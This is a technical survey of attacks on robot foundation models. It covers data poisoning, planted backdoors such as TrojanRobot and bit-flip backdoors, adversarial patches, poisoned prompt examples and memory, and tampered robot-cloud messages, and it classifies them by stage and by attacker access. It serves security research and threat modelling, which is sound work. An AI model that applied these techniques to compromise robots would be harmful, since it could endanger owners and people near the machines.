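# Development-stage and deployment-stage attacks on robot foundation models

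## Robot foundation models and what a threat model specifies

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that developers first train on broad data and then adapt to plan for a robot or control one. An older industrial arm repeats motions that an engineer programmed for one setting, while an arm with a foundation model can take an instruction in ordinary words, such as "put the cup in the box", and attempt it in a room that nobody modelled beforehand. This generality is the model's appeal, but it also gives outsiders ways to influence the robot. Much of the training data, and most of the work behind the weights (the numbers that training sets), comes from people the robot's owner has never met, and the robot's cameras capture whatever anyone places in front of them. An attacker can therefore interfere while developers are building or adapting the model, or manipulate its inputs once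 the robot is in use.

Two designs are common. In the first, a large language model (LLM) acts as a planner. It breaks the instruction into steps (find the cup, grasp it, move it over the box) and leaves the motions to other software. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as choosing among skills the robot can already execute. In the second, a vision-language-action model (VLA) maps camera images and the instruction directly to robot actions. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on the security and privacy of these robots, places LLMs in the planning module and treats VLAs as spanning both planning and control. The difference matters for security because a person or a filter can read a planner's text output before the arm moves, whereas a VLA usually outputs a short list of numbers.

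### From web data to a moving arm

OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion parameters that a team from Stanford, Berkeley and several other institutions released in 2024, is a convenient example to follow from start to finish. Anyone can download it, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the attack and defence studies it surveyed use OpenVLA as their main target. OpenVLA is no longer typical, however. According to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), most recent VLAs build on vision-language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, often with an output stage that produces continuous values.

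OpenVLA began with web-scale pretraining that the robot's developers did not control. It contains a language model, Llama 2, and two image encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, which turn a picture into numbers that the language model can process. Meta and Google made these parts and published the weights, but not the details of the training data, which *OpenVLA* (2024) describes as probably trillions of tokens (fragments of text or image) from the internet. Other researchers had already combined the parts into a vision-language model, Prismatic, by training them on about a million further examples. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) points out that roboticists often cannot see all the data behind the models they adopt, and so may inherit a problem that somebody planted there.

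The OpenVLA team then trained the model on 970,000 recordings of robot demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a community pool of more than 70 datasets. The contributing laboratories controlled what went into each recording, while the team chose which datasets to keep, how heavily to weight them and how to train the model. Each action in the recordings consists of seven numbers: three for the hand's change of position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. The team divided the range of each number into 256 bins and gave each bin a token, overwriting the 256 least used tokens in Llama's vocabulary. OpenVLA therefore outputs each movement as seven tokens in a row, the same way a language model outputs a phrase.

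Formally, a VLA is a policy, a probability distribution over actions given what the robot has observed and what someone has asked of it:

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, \ell)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at time step $t$, $o_{\le t}$ stands for the observations up to that step, $\ell$ is the instruction and $\theta$ the weights. (OpenVLA itself uses only the current image.) Developers usually fit the weights by behaviour cloning, which means training the model to imitate demonstrations. For a dataset $D$ of demonstrations $\tau$ with their instructions, the loss to minimise is

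$$L_{BC}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tau,\ell)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, \ell)\right]$$

The loss is low when the model gives high probability to whatever the demonstrator did next. It doesn't measure whether the action was sensible or safe, so the model learns to reproduce regular flaws in the data. OpenVLA reports an accidental example. Every demonstration in BridgeData V2, one of its source datasets, began with an all-zero action, and a model trained on this data often predicted zeros and froze mid-task. Deleting the first step of each demonstration fixed most of the freezing. An attacker who can edit demonstrations can add such flaws deliberately.

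The team then published a checkpoint, a saved set of weights, and from here the user takes over. A new robot or task generally needs fine-tuning, further training on a small set of examples; in the OpenVLA experiments this took between 10 and 150 demonstrations per task. Updating all 7.2 billion weights occupied eight data-centre GPUs for 5 to 15 hours. Most users prefer low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$, of size $d \times m$, and trains two thin matrices beside it, $B$ of size $d \times r$ and $A$ of size $r \times m$, where $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $m$. For an input $x$ the layer then computes

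$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

With $d = m = 4{,}096$ and $r = 32$, the two thin matrices hold about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. In OpenVLA's tests, LoRA trained 1.4% of the parameters and reached 68.2% success, compared with 69.7% for full fine-tuning. With 33 trials per method, that gap is well within sampling noise. After training, the user can add $BA$ to $W_0$ to get an ordinary checkpoint of the original size that runs no slower.

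The user controls the fine-tuning data and the training run, unless someone else does the fine-tuning. The survey by Li and colleagues considers fine-tuning services that train on whatever demonstrations a customer uploads, so the supplier of the data needs no access to the full model.

The last stage is closed-loop control. The camera takes an image, the model produces an action, a conventional controller moves the motors, and the camera takes another image of the changed scene. The weights stay fixed throughout. OpenVLA repeats this loop about six times a second on a good consumer graphics card. The operator chooses the instruction and owns the robot, but may not own the computer. Sinha and colleagues note that many robot foundation models are too large to run on the robot and depend on a cloud service, which adds a network connection and a provider to the places where something can go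 wrong. In a home or a shop, nobody fully controls what is in front of the camera.

Many newer models predict an action chunk, a sequence of several future actions from one observation, and execute all or part of it before using another image. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) helped to establish the practice. The original OpenVLA does not do this, because generating one action took a third of a second on a data-centre GPU and a chunk of eight would have taken eight times as long. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) introduced a variant, OpenVLA-OFT, that avoids this delay by generating all the actions of a chunk at once. Attack results for OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT therefore concern different control loops, although the two models share their pretraining. While executing a chunk, the robot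 does not respond to new images, and the survey by Li and colleagues treats this interval as an opening for attackers.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Suppose a robot arm in a shop window has to put a cup in a box. A rival might want it to fail in front of customers (the goal), might know which public checkpoint the owner started from but nothing about the later fine-tuning (the knowledge), and might only be able to leave an object on the table (the capability). Changing any one of these changes the problem. For example, a rival who can add recordings to the owner's fine-tuning set can pursue the same goal without entering the shop.

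An attacker's knowledge of a system is distinct from their capability to act on it, though the two are easily confused. Gong and colleagues classify attacks partly by the attacker's access to the system, which they define as visibility and divide into four levels, from none to white-box. An attacker who can read every weight of a public checkpoint may still be unable to change the copy on a particular robot.

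Most attacks on VLAs involve data poisoning, backdoors or adversarial inputs. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants. For example, an attacker could add recordings labelled "put the cup in the box" in which the arm sets the cup down beside the box. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The arm might put the cup in the box every time the owner tests it, but release the cup in mid-air when a certain object is on the table. An attacker can implant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by editing the weights directly. An adversarial input changes what reaches the finished model, without altering its training data or weights. For instance, the attacker could place an adversarial patch, a computed image region that makes the model err, within the camera's view.

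Any of these can serve an untargeted or a targeted attack. An untargeted attack aims only to make the robot fail at its task, such as putting the cup in the box. A targeted attack makes the robot do something the attacker chose, such as handing the cup to a particular person or pushing it off the table. Targeted attacks are generally harder to achieve and more alarming, since an untargeted attack may cause nothing worse than aimless arm movements.

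### Two simulated test beds

Testing attacks on real robot arms is slow and damages equipment, so most of the figures in this field come from simulation, especially from two benchmarks.

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first, which was built to study lifelong learning, meaning whether a robot can keep acquiring skills without losing the old ones. It has 130 tabletop tasks, each with 50 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the simulated arm. VLA researchers mostly use it for a simpler test, fine-tuning a model on the demonstrations for a group of ten tasks and then testing it on the same ten. OpenVLA's results with no attack, each averaged over 1,500 trials, show how much the groups differ.

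| Group | What varies between its ten tasks | Success rate of fine-tuned OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | Where the objects stand | 84.7% |
| LIBERO-Object | Which object the arm must move | 88.4% |
| LIBERO-Goal | What the arm must do with the same objects | 79.2% |
| LIBERO-Long (or LIBERO-10) | Objects, layouts and goals, over longer tasks | 53.7% |

The original model's average success rate is 76.5%, which Kim and colleagues raised to 97.1% with OpenVLA-OFT. These clean success rates affect how attack results should be read. The original model fails 46.3% of LIBERO-Long trials without any attack, so a study that counted every failed task as a success for an untargeted attack would report a 46.3% attack success rate even if the attack had no effect. Papers define attack success rate differently, and some correct for this.

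LIBERO also defines success narrowly. The simulator checks a logical condition, such as whether the cup is in the box, and ends the trial once the condition holds. An arm that knocks over a glass on the way still passes, unless the condition covers the glass.

The second benchmark, SimplerEnv, tests models trained on real recordings in simulated copies of two real laboratory set-ups, one with Google's mobile robot and one with a small WidowX arm. It remains in use; *E-TTS* (2026), for example, reports results on both robots. SimplerEnv offers two kinds of test. Visual matching makes the simulated scene look as much like the real one as possible, while variant aggregation averages results over many changes of lighting, texture and background. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) ran six versions of several robot policies both in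 simulation and on the real Google robot. The correlation between real and simulated success was 0.92 for visual matching and 0.78 for variant aggregation.

That is good evidence that SimplerEnv ranks policies correctly, which was its designers' purpose. They say they were not trying to reproduce exact success rates. Their checks on changed conditions covered things like table textures and camera positions, not patterns computed to fool a model. The Octo-Base policy succeeded in none of its trials when the simulated arm had its default colours, and in 29.3% when the team had matched the colours to the real arm. If a slight colour mismatch can cause total failure, some of the damage an attack does in simulation may come from the simulation itself, so an 80% attack success rate in SimplerEnv is not a forecast for a real arm.

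### Why a small error grows

In closed-loop control, the robot's action determines the next image it receives, whereas a wrong answer in image classification doesn't affect the next image. If the arm drifts a centimetre to the left of the demonstrators' path, the camera shows a scene slightly unlike anything in the training data. The next prediction is then likely to be a little worse, and the arm drifts further.

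In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) bound how much performance a policy can lose through prediction errors. Let $\epsilon$ be the policy's prediction error on the demonstrator's own states and $H$ the number of steps in the task. They prove that for a policy choosing one action at a time, there are environments, even smooth and deterministic ones, in which the loss grows in proportion to $2^H\epsilon$. Executing $k$ actions from each observation lowers the worst case to the order of $(k+1)^{H/k}\epsilon$. Over 20 steps, chunks of ten reduce the multiplier from about a million to 121. Growth is far slower where commands specify absolute positions, on the order of $H^2$ for single steps and $H^2/k$ for chunks.

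In their experiments on LIBERO-10, policies that chose one action at a time succeeded in 19.8% of trials, and those that chose actions in chunks succeeded in 88.7%. These were diffusion policies (which generate actions by gradually removing noise), not VLAs. The gap would probably be smaller for a VLA, since the original OpenVLA reaches 53.7% on the same ten tasks choosing one action at a time.

Researchers disagree about why chunking helps. Zhao and colleagues credited the smaller number of decisions, since each one could go wrong. But Lazzati and colleagues also tested a policy that made a new decision at every step from a slightly old observation, and it scored 86.8%. This result suggests that the number of decisions matters less than the age of the observation, because the robot had drifted less when an older observation was recorded.

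The growth of errors mostly helps an attacker, especially an untargeted one. A push early in the task may be enough to make the arm miss the cup, because the policy's later mistakes add to the error. A targeted attacker has to hold the arm to one chosen course despite the same drift. A patch on the table helps, since it can appear in every new image. Feedback can also work against the attacker. In the OpenVLA trials, the policy sometimes detected an insecure grasp and corrected it. It is hard to predict from single actions whether a disturbance will die out or ruin the task. When Li and colleagues compared policies by their average prediction error on held-out recordings, the correlation with success on the real Google robot was only 0.31. Showing that an attack shifts one predicted action therefore does not establish that it makes the robot fail the task.

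## What the stage of an attack means

A development-stage attack first takes effect on a model's data, training or weights, before the robot is in use. A deployment-stage attack first takes effect on a robot already in use. Many papers call these training-time and inference-time attacks. Inference is the computation a finished model uses to turn inputs into outputs.

An attack's stage depends on when it first takes effect, not on when the attacker prepares it or when it causes harm. An attacker may spend weeks computing an adversarial patch against a downloaded copy of the model, but this is a deployment-stage attack because nothing happens to the victim's robot until the patch comes into view of its camera. If someone slips bad demonstrations into a dataset in spring and a robot arm trained on it first drops a cup in autumn, this is a development-stage attack because the dataset was already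 corrupt in spring.

### Older versions of the distinction

Machine-learning security had a version of this distinction long before robots ran on foundation models. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno et al., 2006) separated causative attacks, which influence how a system trains, from exploratory attacks, which probe or exploit the trained system without affecting its training. These categories depend on what the attacker influences, and only loosely on when the attack happens. Barreno and colleagues had in mind spam filters and intrusion detectors, which often retrain on the traffic they handle. A spammer can therefore mount a causative attack on a filter in daily use by sending messages that will end up in its training data.

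The 2025 edition of the adversarial machine learning taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer to a timeline. It places poisoning at the training stage and evasion, meaning altered inputs that make a finished model err, at the deployment stage. For a classifier that is trained once and then released, the two criteria, when an attack happens and what it alters, almost always agree, because attackers alter the training before release and can usually alter only the inputs afterward. The criteria disagree more often for robots.

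### Three schemes from 2026

In April 2026 Li and colleagues applied the division into training time and inference time twice, to attacks and to defences. The pairing is useful because the two need not match: an owner may answer an attack on the training data with a monitor on the running robot. Their formal statement of the division is narrow, though. Training-time attacks corrupt the demonstrations $D$, and inference-time attacks manipulate observations and instructions. With one addition to their notation, the whole process is

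$$\theta = \mathrm{Train}(D), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid o_{\le t}, \ell, c)$$

The added term $c$ stands for any other text the model reads, such as worked examples or notes on past tasks. The statement doesn't cover an attacker who changes $\theta$ without changing $D$, who changes $c$, or who changes $a_t$ after the model has produced it.

In June, Gong and colleagues instead divided a robot's life cycle into six stages: specification, development, integration, deployment, maintenance and decommissioning. They label each risk with the stage at which it enters. Development covers datasets, pretraining and fine-tuning. Integration means assembling the model and other components into a complete robot and testing it. Maintenance includes updates, retraining and continual learning, in which a robot keeps training while it operates.

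The finer scale has so far done little to separate attacks, though it looks well suited to awkward cases. Every security attack in their tables is labelled development or deployment, and maintenance appears only beside some defences and privacy risks. Perhaps nobody has studied attacks on the other stages. The people assigning labels may also default to the two familiar ones, since at least one attack they label development better fits their own description of integration.

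In August Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, started from place rather than time. They assign an attack to the first trust boundary it breaks, a trust boundary being a point at which one part of a system accepts information from another and acts on it. They write an attack as

$$\mathcal{A} = \langle B_0, M, P, E \rangle$$

where $B_0$ is the first boundary the attacker compromises, $M$ the technique, $P$ the path along which the damage spreads and $E$ the final effect. Suppose someone props up a sign telling the robot to put the cup on the floor. If the camera reads the sign correctly and the model wrongly obeys it, the first broken boundary concerns how much authority text in the scene should have. If the attacker distorts the image itself, it is perception. In both cases the cup may end up on the floor, which is why they refuse to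 classify by outcome.

Their scheme has twelve such entry points, or attack surfaces. Only one, "model, data and supply chain", comes before deployment, and the other eleven cover what can happen afterwards. The surface already indicates the stage, but the scheme also records the stage in a separate field. If an attack fits more than one surface, they ask twelve questions in a fixed order, and the first "yes" decides which surface applies. The first question is whether someone wrote a malicious influence into training, fine-tuning or the distribution of a model or component.

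### Why most backdoors belong to development

A backdoor seems to span both stages, because the attacker puts the hidden behaviour into the model during development (implantation) and a trigger sets it off during deployment (activation).

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *TrojanRobot*, define a robot backdoor by two conditions on the altered policy $\pi'$. Let $x$ be an ordinary input (an instruction and a camera image), $A(x)$ the same input with the trigger added, $S_a$ the actions the user asked for and $S_b$ the actions the attacker wants. In slightly simplified notation, the conditions are

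$$\Pr[\pi'(x) \neq S_a] \le \sigma, \qquad \Pr[\pi'(A(x)) = S_b] \ge \gamma$$

with $\sigma$ small and $\gamma$ large. The first condition keeps the backdoor hidden while the owner tests the robot, and the second makes it useful to the attacker. (For an untargeted backdoor, it is enough that the policy fails to carry out $S_a$ when the trigger is present.) Both conditions describe $\pi'$, so the alteration must be in place before the trigger can do anything. Show the same object to the unaltered policy and it should carry on with the task. An adversarial patch is different in exactly this respect, since it makes an unaltered model err.

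The attack therefore first takes effect at implantation, and this determines its stage. Activation may not involve the attacker. The trigger could be a common object that a customer sets down, and Li and colleagues describe a backdoor triggered by the arm's starting position, which requires no added object. Liu and colleagues reach the same classification by distinguishing the surface on which someone implants a backdoor from the "trigger carrier", the channel through which the trigger later arrives. They point out that without this distinction, every backdoor with a visible trigger would look like an attack on perception.

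The two conditions for a backdoor do not require an attacker to implant it before the robot goes into use, so a backdoor is not by definition a development-stage attack. Most published backdoor attacks on VLAs do happen at that stage, through poisoned demonstrations, malicious fine-tuning or an altered checkpoint.

### Poisoned examples and poisoned memory

An attack usually alters data or weights if it happens before the robot is in use, and inputs if it happens afterwards. Both of the larger reviews classify four unusual attacks, and their classifications give a first idea of where guessing from the stage fails.

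| Attack | Stage in Gong and colleagues | Surfaces in Liu and colleagues, in their order |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples in a planner's prompt | Deployment | Context and memory; model, data and supply chain |
| Backdoored vision module added to the robot's software | Development | Model, data and supply chain; perception and sensors |
| Altered messages between a robot and a cloud model | Deployment | Middleware, network and external services; action and tool interfaces |
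| Booby-trapped package for the robot's communication software | Development | Middleware, network and external services; model, data and supply chain |

The examples in the top row are used for in-context learning. A planner's prompt often contains a few instructions, each paired with the robot code that carries it out, and the LLM imitates these examples without changing its weights. *Compromising LLM Driven Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes an attack on this practice. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, poisoning a few of the examples leads the planner to write defective programs when certain words or visual conditions appear.

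Gong and colleagues list this attack under "model compromise", their heading for tampering with a model, its training or its adaptation, and place it in the deployment stage. The combination is odd because the attack doesn't change the model. Its examples serve the same purpose as training data, but the model receives them as input.

The timing of the attack is also debatable. If the robot's developer copied the poisoned examples from a public library, the prompt was corrupt before deployment, and the attack belongs to development. If the robot instead fetches examples as it works, and an attacker alters the library after deployment, the attack belongs to deployment. The text and its effect could be identical in both cases. Calling both deployment attacks would confuse inference with deployment, because the model always reads its examples at inference, but the attacker may have changed them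 long before.

Attacks on long-term memory are easier to assign to a stage. Some robot agents keep notes on past tasks and retrieve them when a similar task comes up. An attacker who gets the shop-window arm to record that its owner likes cups beside the box has attacked a robot in use, so this is a deployment-stage attack. But the altered memory behaves more like training data than like an ordinary input. Liu and colleagues note that a prompt injection (instructions inserted into text the model reads) often stops working once the text is gone, whereas a poisoned memory can return as "experience" in many later tasks. Automatic summaries may entrench it further.

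This is still mostly argument. Only 2 of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues collected fall under context and memory, the contextual backdoor and a prompt injection that works across text and images. Neither shows a robot misled by its own long-term notes. The attack is also harder to classify if the owner copies poisoned notes to ten new robot arms. The poison reaches those arms before they go into use, so for them the attack belongs to development.

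### A module added at assembly, a message changed in transit

TrojanRobot shows that an attack can happen before deployment without interfering with anyone's training. It targets a robot in which an LLM planner names objects and a separate perception module, a vision-language model, finds them. Wang and colleagues assume that the owner has outsourced the assembly of this software to a dishonest provider, who inserts an extra vision-language model between the planner and the perception module.

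The extra module receives the camera image and the list of object names. It passes the list on unchanged unless the trigger object is in view, in which case it alters the list and the perception module finds the wrong objects. The alteration can swap two objects, so that the arm tries to put the bin in the rubbish instead of the rubbish in the bin. It can also name the same object throughout, which leaves everything where it was, or substitute a target of the attacker's choice. Wang and colleagues built the attack on a real UR3e arm, with GPT-4-turbo as the planner, four different models in the perception role and 18 everyday instructions.

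The attacker is assumed to know nothing about the training data or weights of the existing modules, and cannot modify or replace any of them. But the attacker is also assumed to know the format of the data that passes between modules and to be able to add a component to the robot's software, which gives the attacker a great deal of power over the finished system.

Wang and colleagues call their attack "policy-training-data-free". If $D_i$ is the training set of the robot's $i$-th model before the attack and $D'_i$ the same set afterwards, then

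$$D'_i = D_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

Li and colleagues' narrow definition of a training-time attack requires a corrupted $D$, so it excludes this attack. In one version, the provider fine-tunes the extra module on 270 examples. In the other, the module is GPT-4o, a commercial model, with malicious standing instructions, and nobody trains anything. A definition that mentions only data, training and weights would not cover the second version, although the robot is compromised before its first task. "Integration", as Gong and colleagues use the word, is the most accurate label for when this attack happens, although they chose "development".

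Shaikh, Varol and Virkki (2025), whose study Gong and colleagues summarise, considered an attacker on the network between a robot vacuum cleaner and the cloud LLM it consults. The attacker can remove obstacles from the robot's report, falsify the user's feedback, or replace a safe reply with an unsafe motor command, all without changing the robot's software or the cloud model. Both questions clearly place this attack at the deployment stage, because it happens while the robot is in use and alters messages.

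Yet the eavesdropper and TrojanRobot's extra module both sit between two components and rewrite what one sends to the other. The dishonest provider installs the module in advance, while the eavesdropper has to intercept messages as the robot runs. Because both attacks alter the same thing, their stage depends only on when the attacker acts.

### Updates and continual learning

Most robots receive new software after they ship, so a development-stage attack can reach a robot that is already in use. Suppose the shop-window arm has worked for a year when its maker sends out a new checkpoint that someone has poisoned. This is a development-stage attack because the weights were corrupted before that checkpoint ran on any robot, and the attacker has the methods available during development.

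An attack's stage is best judged relative to the version of the model it affects. An update is a small round of development followed by a new deployment, so a checkpoint that is corrupt before it starts to run comes from a development-stage attack, whether the attacker poisoned the maker's data or swapped the file on its way to the robot. The six-stage scheme would allow this to be called a maintenance attack, but that label shows only that the attack involved an update, not at what point the attacker got in.

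Neither large review tabulates a poisoned model update, though there are signs that such an attack is possible. Gong and colleagues describe update channels as part of supply-chain compromise. They also report that Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) identified over-the-air updating as one of the services on a humanoid robot that could expose data or let an intruder in. The closest demonstrated case is the malicious package in the table. Sakib and colleagues (2025) showed that a tampered security package for ROS 2, software that many robots use to pass messages between components, can steal credentials. The attacker can then send false commands that the robot accepts as genuine. Under the version rule, this attack belongs to development because the package was malicious before it ran. Gong and colleagues also put it there.

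This answer relies on a model having distinct versions, which continual learning removes. If an arm adjusts its weights every night using the day's recordings, a visitor who repeatedly stages misleading scenes is both manipulating a robot in use and poisoning its training data. In the 2006 terminology, the attack is causative. Classified by date, it is a deployment-stage attack on the current weights and arguably also a development-stage attack on the weights produced that night. The same problem arose with the spam filter, but it would be worse in a fleet of robots that pool their recordings, because a scene staged in front of one arm could alter the weights of all the others.

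### Flipped bits in a running robot

Attacks on the memory of a running computer show the clearest conflict between when an attack happens and what it targets. A model's weights are stored there as bits, so a fault that turns a 0 into a 1 changes a weight. One known method, Rowhammer, causes such faults by rapidly and repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip, which disturbs the bits in neighbouring rows.

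*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how few bit flips would disable a VLA. The weights were stored as 8-bit integers, a common way to fit a large model on a small computer, and the attacker was assumed to know the architecture and weights and share the machine's memory. On LIBERO-Spatial, three well-chosen flips cut the original OpenVLA's success rate from 88% to zero in 50 trials. The other three task groups needed between one and five flips. OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous values directly, collapsed after a single flip.

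Models that generate actions by flow matching, which refines random noise over several steps, were much harder to break. $\pi_0$ needed about 100 bit flips, and its successor $\pi_{0.5}$ needed about 300. The choice of bits matters more than their number, since 300 random flips left the original OpenVLA close to its normal success rate.

*FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) implants a backdoor with 68 bit flips. The aim is to make the robot fail whenever a trigger object is visible, without steering it toward any particular action. The attacker can read the model's weights and internal signals, flip selected bits and later place the trigger object in view, but cannot fine-tune the model or access its training data or training process. Sixty of the flips make one internal channel respond strongly to the trigger object and very little to anything else. The other eight increase the effect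 of that response on the robot's actions.

Zhao and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 on four LIBERO groups. Their attack success rate (ASR) combines the damage done when the trigger is present with the performance that remains when it is absent:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{SR_0^{+} - SR^{+}}{SR_0^{+}} \cdot \frac{SR^{c}}{SR_0^{c}}\right)$$

Here $SR$ is the task success rate, the subscript 0 marks the original model, and the superscripts $+$ and $c$ mark scenes with the trigger and clean scenes. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial, success with the trigger in view fell from 97.18% to 9.86%, while clean success went from 97.60% to 98.00%, which gives an ASR of 90.22%. The eight ASRs ranged from that value to 100%, and clean success never fell by more than 1.5 percentage points. The original model's 97.18% is the important control because it shows that the trigger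 object did almost no harm until someone altered the weights.

The two studies appear to disagree on some points. Sixty-eight random flips reduced success to zero in FlipVLA's experiments, whereas 300 did little in the other study, probably because of the number format. FlipVLA's weights were 16-bit floating-point numbers, in which one flipped exponent bit can make a weight enormous, while a flip in an 8-bit integer changes it by a bounded amount. Gao and colleagues also tried to implant a triggered backdoor but failed because clean success dropped to zero within 10 to 30 flips. They used a different model, number format and search method, so their failure doesn't refute FlipVLA, but it suggests that stealth is hard to achieve by flipping bits.

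Neither team caused the faults physically. FlipVLA's results come from simulation. Gao and colleagues tested a real arm, but a collaborator used software to change the weights as 100 bit flips would. The arm then put a block in a bowl in 0 of 20 attempts, compared with 14 of 20 for the intact model and 16 of 20 after an equal number of random changes. This is good evidence that such weights disable a real robot, but it doesn't show that an attacker could produce them from outside. Earlier hardware work on graphics memory, which Gao and colleagues cite, achieved eight flips. Eight would be enough for the most fragile models if the flips could land on the right bits, but it is far short of FlipVLA's 68 or the hundreds that flow-matching models need.

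If someone did deliver these bit flips, the attack would first take effect on a robot in use, by altering its weights. It would therefore be a deployment-stage attack, even though weights are a typical target of development-stage attacks. In FlipVLA, the backdoor is both implanted and activated after launch. If an attacker instead wrote the same 68 changes into a checkpoint file before the owner downloaded it, the resulting model would be identical, but the attack would be a development-stage one. The ordered questions of Liu and colleagues don't clearly classify the bit-flip attack. The flips involve no training, distribution, input or message, and the questions about internal representations concern what the model computes rather than its stored weights. None of the 58 records in Liu and colleagues' work is a bit-flip attack, so this gap did not come up.

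### The definition that fits best

These cases are easiest to sort if the stage depends only on when the attack first changes something. An attack is development-stage if that happens before the affected version of the robot goes into use, and deployment-stage if that version is already in use. The threat model should state separately whether the attack changes data, weights, a component, the context, an input or a message. The definition covers TrojanRobot's extra module because it counts changes to any part of the system. The poisoned update is development-stage because the attack changes it before the updated version goes into use.

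One could instead classify attacks by target, as the causative/exploratory distinction roughly does. That would group flipped bits with poisoned checkpoints, even though an owner who inspects every file before launch might catch a bad checkpoint but can't catch a bit flip that hasn't happened yet. The label "training-time" has a related problem, because it suggests that every early attack works through training. Using "training-time" and "inference-time" as synonyms for the development and deployment stages is harmless in ordinary cases but misleading in most of the hard ones.

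Some cases remain unclear. Continual learning has no agreed point at which one version ends and the next begins. "In use" is also vague, because engineers testing a robot in a shop's back room would say it is in use, while the shop would say it is still in development. The provider of a cloud model may replace the weights without telling anyone, so the robot's owner may not know that there is a new version. For poisoned examples in a prompt, the stage depends on when the text arrived, which the owner may not be able to find out later.

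## What white-box and black-box access mean for a robot

Papers on robot security usually describe an attacker's access as white-box or black-box. An attacker with white-box access can see a model's weights and internal computations, while one with black-box access can only supply inputs and observe outputs. These terms suit an image classifier on a server, because an outsider can do little except inspect or query it. But many people handle a robot foundation model before it controls a robot, and some of them have powers over it that neither term describes.

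### Six separate powers

In the notation of the previous section, developers compute the weights as $\theta = \mathrm{Train}(D)$, and the robot then draws each action $a_t$ from $\pi_\theta$, given its observations $o_{\le t}$ and an instruction $\ell$. An attacker might be able to interfere with any of these quantities.

| Power | What the attacker reaches | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | $\theta$, without altering it | Anyone, if the developer has published the checkpoint |
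| Changing the weights | $\theta$ | Whoever publishes or hosts the checkpoint |
| Supplying training data | Part of $D$ | A laboratory that contributes to a shared dataset |
| Controlling the training procedure | $\mathrm{Train}$ | A company that fine-tunes models for others |
| Sending queries | $o$ and $\ell$ going in, $a$ coming out | A customer of a cloud service |
| Placing things in the robot's surroundings | $o$, by way of the camera | A visitor to the shop |

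An attacker can have most of these powers without the others. For example, a laboratory that contributes bad recordings may never see the model trained on them. Control of training is the main exception, since whoever runs the training also gets the weights. The list leaves out some powers, such as adding a component to the robot's software, as TrojanRobot's dishonest provider does, or rewriting messages, as the eavesdropper on the robot vacuum cleaner does.

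Black-box access can vary a great deal. Gong and colleagues count both API calls and interactions with a robot as black-box access. But a cloud customer can send thousands of slightly different images and record the exact numbers returned, whereas a person at the shop window sees the arm move once per attempt, in front of the staff.

### Stage against access in 23 attacks

Gong and colleagues define four levels of access. "None" means that the attack doesn't depend on system access. Black-box access is limited to controlled inputs and outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of internal signals, such as activations or logits (the raw scores from which a model chooses its output), but doesn't include all the parameters. White-box access is full access to a model or to system internals, "including architecture, parameters, adapters, or training pipelines".

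Because of the "or" in that definition, an attacker who can read the parameters but change nothing is white-box, and so is one who can reach the training pipeline. Reading parameters gives an attacker knowledge, while access to the training pipeline often gives the ability to act. The scale therefore mixes knowledge with capability, which a threat model should state separately.

Their table of risks to the foundation model itself contains 23 security attacks. Sorted by stage and access, they fall into a striking pattern.

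| Stage | White-box | Gray-box | Black-box | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Deployment | 4 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 16 |

These counts leave out two entries on misalignment, which involve no attacker. The reviewers do use the label "gray-box" for some attacks on the surrounding infrastructure, including the eavesdropping attack on the vacuum cleaner and three attacks on teams of robots.

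Taken at face value, the table shows that attacking a model during development requires an insider, while outsiders can carry out most attacks on a deployed robot. Gong and colleagues similarly write that attacks which compromise the model typically require "restrictive white-box access and control over the training pipeline". An owner who trusted this could secure the weights and the training run and worry mainly about attacks after launch.

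### The disputed labels of GoBA and ATAAT

GoBA, one of the seven development-stage attacks, plants a backdoor by adding demonstrations in which a physical object serves as the trigger. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can insert a small number of demonstrations into a dataset but has no other control of training and doesn't know the model's weights or architecture. The attacker might publish the poisoned dataset online and wait for someone to train on it. Zhou and colleagues criticize earlier backdoor attacks on VLAs for mostly assuming white-box access and present GoBA as more practical, but Gong and colleagues label GoBA white-box.

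Li and colleagues call the same attack black-box because it needs no access to the model's parameters at inference time. Hardly any backdoor needs such access once it is in place, so this is a weak test. BadVLA would also count as black-box, even though its attacker controls the fine-tuning.

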